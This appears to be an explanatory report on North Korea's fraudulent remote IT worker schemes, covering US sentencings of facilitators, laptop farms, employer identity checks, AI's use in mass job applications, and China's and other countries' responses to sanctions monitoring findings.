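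In April 2026 a federal judge sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. They and four other facilitators received nearly $700,000, equal to about 14% of the money raised for North Korea. The announcement mentions AI only because one victim was a defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. The workers may have used chatbots, but prosecutors explained how the scheme worked without mentioning them.

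Another facilitator, a Ukrainian named Oleksandr Didenko, received a five-year sentence for selling stolen American identities that helped workers get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. CyberScoop reported that he managed up to 871 identities and sent a computer to an Arizona laptop farm, whose operator, Christina Chapman, received eight and a half years.

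These prosecutions have made large farms riskier. The FBI says that teams now use more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that one raid does less damage. It issued that warning on the same day as the charges against 14 alleged helpers that Reddy reported. An FBI agent told the Wall Street Journal that the largest farm found so far had about 100 laptops, and that the whole fraud would need the help of thousands of Americans.

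The Nisos team looked for such people on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often choosing those short of money. It offered half the salary to someone who would act as the employee, or $300 to someone who would take a drug test. Accomplices risk prosecution, and the FBI warns that IT workers have threatened violence to make Americans keep helping them.

North Korean IT workers often pay to have their wages sent through someone else's bank account, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning that several governments issued in July. They may also ask to be paid in cryptocurrency or through a money transfer service. A payment account in a name other than the employee's is therefore a warning sign, even if the interview went well.

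### Whether AI replaces skill or raises volume

AI probably does both, but the evidence is stronger that it increases the number of applications. Tailoring a résumé used to take time, and a worker who sends 25 a day is unlikely to be writing each one by hand. But it is hard to say how much of the increase AI caused without comparable figures for a team that did not use it. Offers were rare, so much of the extra volume was wasted, though this may not matter to the team when one job can pay $55,000 to $230,000 a year.

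AI seems to make up for weak English and gaps in technical knowledge, but many of these workers are not beginners. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that North Korea selects and trains them at elite institutions such as Kim Chaek University of Technology, and that some specialise in AI. The July alert also describes them as often highly skilled. Jasmine was unskilled, but her team had developers to do the technical work, so her case is better evidence for division of labour than for AI replacing programmers.

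AI models have become much better at programming since Okta's study, so a weak developer could probably keep a job longer now than in early 2025. That could eventually reduce demand for subcontractors, but as of October 2026 the FBI was seeing teams use more of them.

### How employers can check

The FBI recommends "identity in depth", checking identity repeatedly during hiring and employment and considering weak signals together. No single signal is reliable, since many honest employees use a VPN, work odd hours or dislike appearing on camera. But an employee who does all three and has a laptop connected to remote-control hardware deserves a closer look.

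This approach fits the cases Huntress investigated in 2026. Huntress identified five likely North Korean workers, in jobs that included sales and medicine as well as IT. The clues came mainly from network connections, hardware and documents, so they would have been useful even if every interview had gone perfectly. Huntress found the fifth worker by searching other clients' computers for the remote-control hardware it had seen in the fourth case. The name and birth date on that worker's papers matched those of a real person whose police mugshot was online, but the mugshot showed a different face.

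Awkward, machine-translated language is becoming a less useful warning sign because, according to the July alert, large language models can now produce convincing profiles and messages. To detect deepfakes, Unit 42 suggested asking candidates to turn their heads or pass a hand in front of their faces. This check is free, but Unit 42's test is from 2025 and deepfakes are likely to improve. The check also cannot detect an American who is paid to appear in the interview without a deepfake.

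Stricter checks can harm honest applicants, and the FBI warns that the risk of false positives is unusually high. It advises against relying on lists of suspicious names, which can block qualified people and hurt victims of identity theft. It suggests requiring a US passport, several forms of identification or live verification. The July alert also recommends in-person interviews, but warns that some workers now send a proxy to meet the client.

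## What China has done

China hosts more North Korean IT workers than any other country, although in 2017 it voted for the UN resolution that required their return by December 2019. It has since sent some North Korean workers home and let others in. It has also begun to watch the IT workers more closely, apparently because it suspects some of them of spying on China. China says it obeys UN sanctions but rejects those the United States imposes on its own.

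### The official position

In July 2023, when a reporter asked about a letter on oil tankers and the UN sanctions, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said, "China has always earnestly fulfilled its international obligations" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). That September, she said that the resolutions call for dialogue as well as sanctions and that China opposes stressing sanctions while neglecting dialogue, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon's Emphasis on 'Role Toward North Korea' Met with China's Call*. The resolutions do support a return to talks, but they require countries to send North Korean workers home whether or not talks are taking place.

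China objects to any sanctions that the Security Council has not approved. Lu Kang, a foreign ministry spokesman, called this position "clear and consistent", as quoted in NK News' *China opposed to new U.S. sanctions on North Korea*. In January 2022 Washington sanctioned six North Koreans, a Russian and a Russian firm over North Korea's weapons programmes. The foreign ministry replied that such measures worsen confrontation, according to NK News' *China takes aim at US after new North Korea sanctions go into effect* (2022). On another occasion the ministry said it would handle breaches under Chinese law and without American help, NK News reported. China has applied the same principle to EU sanctions over Russia. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the EU's Inclusion of Chinese Companies*, its Ministry of Commerce rejected "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of one country's laws against people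 and companies in another.

Resolution 2397 required China to send home the North Koreans who worked at Yanbian Silverstar. The US Treasury had also designated the firm, but such a designation binds Americans, so it gave China no duty to freeze the firm's property.

Chinese officials have said much less about IT workers in particular. In May 2025, Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded to a report by Strider, an American intelligence firm, on Chinese companies linked to the fraud. He said he was not aware of the specifics, and added, "We oppose false allegations and smears which have no factual ground at all" (Gerut 2025, *Chinese companies are secretly powering North Korea’s global IT workers scheme*, Fortune). This general denial did little to address the evidence.

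China's foreign ministry took a similar line in March 2025, after the United States indicted 12 Chinese nationals for hacking. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025), it called the accusations groundless and told Washington to stop abusing sanctions. That case did not involve North Korean IT workers, but the response suggests how Beijing would answer questions about the indictments that do.

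### The end of the UN panel

The UN Panel of Experts, which included Chinese and Russian nationals, needed the Security Council to renew its mandate every year. When a reporter asked on 22 March 2024 whether China supported an extension, the foreign ministry spokesman said he was "not aware of the situation", according to Asia Business Daily's *China Delays Position on Extending UN Security Council Expert Panel*. Six days later Russia vetoed the extension, which ended the panel. China abstained, and the other 13 Council members voted in favour.

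The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the MSMT that October to do similar work. Neither China nor Russia is a member. North Korea's foreign minister called the team "completely unlawful and illegitimate", according to *North Korea slams new-US-led sanctions monitoring team as 'unlawful'* (2024) from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. In October 2025, Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, announced that the members had urged the Security Council to restore the panel.

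The MSMT has no UN mandate, although Greig's *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (2026) attributes the team's October 2025 study to the UN. The lack of a mandate gives China an easy reason to ignore the study's findings. Many of the claims about China are also hard to check because they rest on information from unnamed member states. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by 38 North, a website specialising in North Korea, describes the study as one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations. 38 North is not entirely detached, because the MSMT used its research on animators in China.

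The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team now gives countries a chance to respond before it publishes. It says it notified 35 countries ahead of its September 2026 report and promised to include replies that contained new and substantive information.

In October 2026 the United States, the EU and Australia also used the findings of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to impose their own sanctions on people and organisations involved in North Korea's overseas labour, cyber operations or illegal cooperation with Russia (春夏冬, 2026, *北朝鮮制裁で11か国とEUが共同声明 国連の監視役なき後のMSMT報告受け、米豪EUが指定*). China does not recognise sanctions of this kind.

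### Workers sent home and workers let in

China reduced its North Korean workforce for a time. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that throughout 2024 China sent home numerous groups of up to a few hundred workers, including IT workers.

China was less responsive to information about particular teams. In 2024 one MSMT member told it about four IT delegations: Korea Mangyongdae, Shenyang Geumpungri, the State Informatization Bureau and an animation studio in Dalian. China gave no sign of having acted on this, or on details MSMT members passed on about five traders who allegedly turned stolen cryptocurrency into cash for North Korean hackers. For one trader, Wu Huihui, the details included a passport, six bank accounts and evidence of more than a dozen transactions.

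China may have acted without telling anyone, and the groups it sent home may have included some members of the four delegations. But Korea Mangyongdae, at least, still had delegations in China when the US Treasury sanctioned it after the October 2025 report.

The reduction did not last. The MSMT estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 North Korean workers of all kinds left China between 2023 and 2025. The roughly 10,000 who arrived in the year to January 2026 would replace at least half of them. These figures are a poor guide to the number of IT workers, because IT workers probably make up between 1% and 8% of the North Korean workforce in China, judging by the MSMT's separate estimates for the two groups.

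North Korea still sent some workers to China in 2024, the year of the mass returns. In early October it sent about 150 labourers to Jilin province, most of them through the customs house at Hyesan, according to Daily NK's *Despite UN ban, North Korea dispatches around 150 laborers to China* (2024). Hyesan is across the border from a part of Jilin outside Yanbian.

More North Korean workers seem to have entered China after Kim Jong Un met Xi Jinping in September 2025. The following month, groups of 40 to 50 went to seafood plants in Dandong and nearby Donggang, according to a Daily NK report cited by The Insider (2025). Daily NK (2026) reported that about 200 workers crossed the bridge from Sinuiju to Dandong by bus on 12 April 2026. Chinese border officers almost certainly noticed them.

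Another Daily NK report from 2026 said that most workers crossed at around 5 a.m., when few people were about, and that 20,000 more would come by early September. That would be twice the MSMT's estimate for the whole of the previous year. The forecast came from one anonymous source and may have been too high, but the MSMT also expects arrivals to increase.

These accounts describe no action by the authorities in Jilin or Yanbian, and Liu's reply to Fortune did not address the workers' use of AI.

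### China as a target

Chinese authorities have been stricter with North Korean IT workers than with factory workers, and China's own security seems to be the main reason. In April 2025 Chinese police reportedly arrested an IT worker for allegedly stealing military secrets. Greig quotes this from the MSMT's September 2026 report, which also describes closer surveillance of IT workers and, as of July 2025, difficulty entering China.

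North Korean companies looked for ways around the restrictions. One tried to get residence permits for its IT workers by presenting them as employees of a trading company, and others tried to bring theirs in as garment workers. Another leased a building in Sinuiju, on the North Korean side of the border, where its workers could use Chinese internet.

The restrictions may not have lasted long. The IT workers' reported crossing into Dandong in late August 2025 suggests that China had begun to let such workers in again. They had waited months to leave, which fits with the MSMT's account of trouble at the border in July.

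China also has reason for concern because, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, workers from Korea Mangyongdae fraudulently got jobs with a Chinese regional hospital network in October and November 2023, which put its medical systems and patient data at risk. The team does not report any theft of patient data.

Kyonghung IT, the company based near Dandong, built gambling websites. It typically asked for $5,000 to develop one and $2,000 to $5,000 a month to maintain it. Its workers also took account information from the websites' databases and sold personal data to third parties. They advertised on WeChat and usually posed as Chinese, so some of their clients were probably in China, where online gambling is illegal. Chinese police could therefore pursue a company like this without enforcing sanctions.

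### Companies, banks and borrowed identities

Some Chinese partners know that they are dealing with North Koreans. Won Gil Su, who ran the IT company in Yanbian, told NK News that he employed North Koreans. According to an undated Daily NK report, a small IT company in Shenyang signed a contract with a North Korean software company for a joint venture to develop AI security products. About 30 developers would work from North Pyongan province, in North Korea, and sell their products under the venture's name.

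The Chinese company would receive joint patents or a share of the royalties, and could claim subsidies and tax breaks from the local government. The source said small Chinese companies generally understand that local governments overlook such deals. This is the most direct claim of official tolerance, but it comes from one anonymous source, who was describing a plan. If the venture did go ahead, it would breach the UN ban on joint ventures with North Korean entities, even though no worker crossed the border.

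Individuals have also helped, including a Chinese citizen who, according to the MSMT, knowingly let North Koreans use his identity to open and verify accounts. Both the Dalian animation studio and North Korean hackers relied on him. In 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against eight people from China and Taiwan over the scheme that Zhenxing Wang helped run from New Jersey. Wang has since gone to prison, but his conviction does not establish what each of the others knew.

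The evidence against many companies is much weaker. Strider began with Liaoning China Trade Industry, the sanctioned equipment supplier, and found 35 other Chinese companies with personal or organisational ties to it, including wholesalers of cosmetics, textiles and minerals. Gerut reports that Strider thought the 35 deserved further investigation but did not conclude that any had helped IT workers. Her headline claim that Chinese companies are "secretly powering" the fraud goes further than this evidence allows. A shared director or shareholder is a reason to examine a company's shipments and payments, but an ordinary trading company could have one too.

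Banks are harder to judge because they may see only a Chinese customer's name. The MSMT lists 18 Chinese banks that North Koreans and their proxies have used, including the country's largest. In some cases a Chinese citizen lends an account, and in others a North Korean opens one with a Chinese identity. Hackers also receive money through bank cards registered to Chinese people. The MSMT says it does not assign blame to particular companies, so its list is not evidence that the banks knew who was using the accounts.

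Three of the 18 are regional banks from Liaoning, and none is a regional bank from Jilin. This fits other recent evidence pointing to Liaoning, but it does not rule out accounts in Yanbian, because the national banks have branches in both provinces.

In 2025 a North Korean hacking group obtained accounts with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, as others had with ChatGPT. These accounts likewise do not show that either company wanted North Korean users.

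### How other countries responded

According to Greig, the MSMT's September 2026 report credited Argentina, Pakistan, Laos and Vietnam with taking meaningful steps in response to its findings on IT workers. Argentina opened an investigation into a woman suspected of laundering IT workers' earnings through payment accounts, and froze some assets. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger of identity documents, and its federal investigators are looking into two other people.

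Greig gives less detail about Vietnam. The only measures he describes are US sanctions from March 2026 on people and companies in Vietnam and Laos. The US acted on the findings, but Greig doesn't describe any action by the Vietnamese government.

These countries had an easier task than China. Argentina and Pakistan were dealing with a few suspected facilitators, and Laos had a few dozen IT workers, while China had more than a thousand. China may well have sent home more IT workers in 2024 than Laos ever had. But the number of workers does not explain why China gave no answer about four named delegations when Laos answered about named individuals.

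In July 2026 Laos told the MSMT that 19 of the North Koreans it had identified had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, and all had left by 2025. Laos denied that several of the companies existed, and said it had set up a national committee to investigate IT workers and carry out the UN resolutions. Laotian surveillance had already pushed IT workers out of the capital to the smaller town of Vang Vieng. The MSMT's October 2025 report lists members of one Laos delegation who had moved to China instead of going home.
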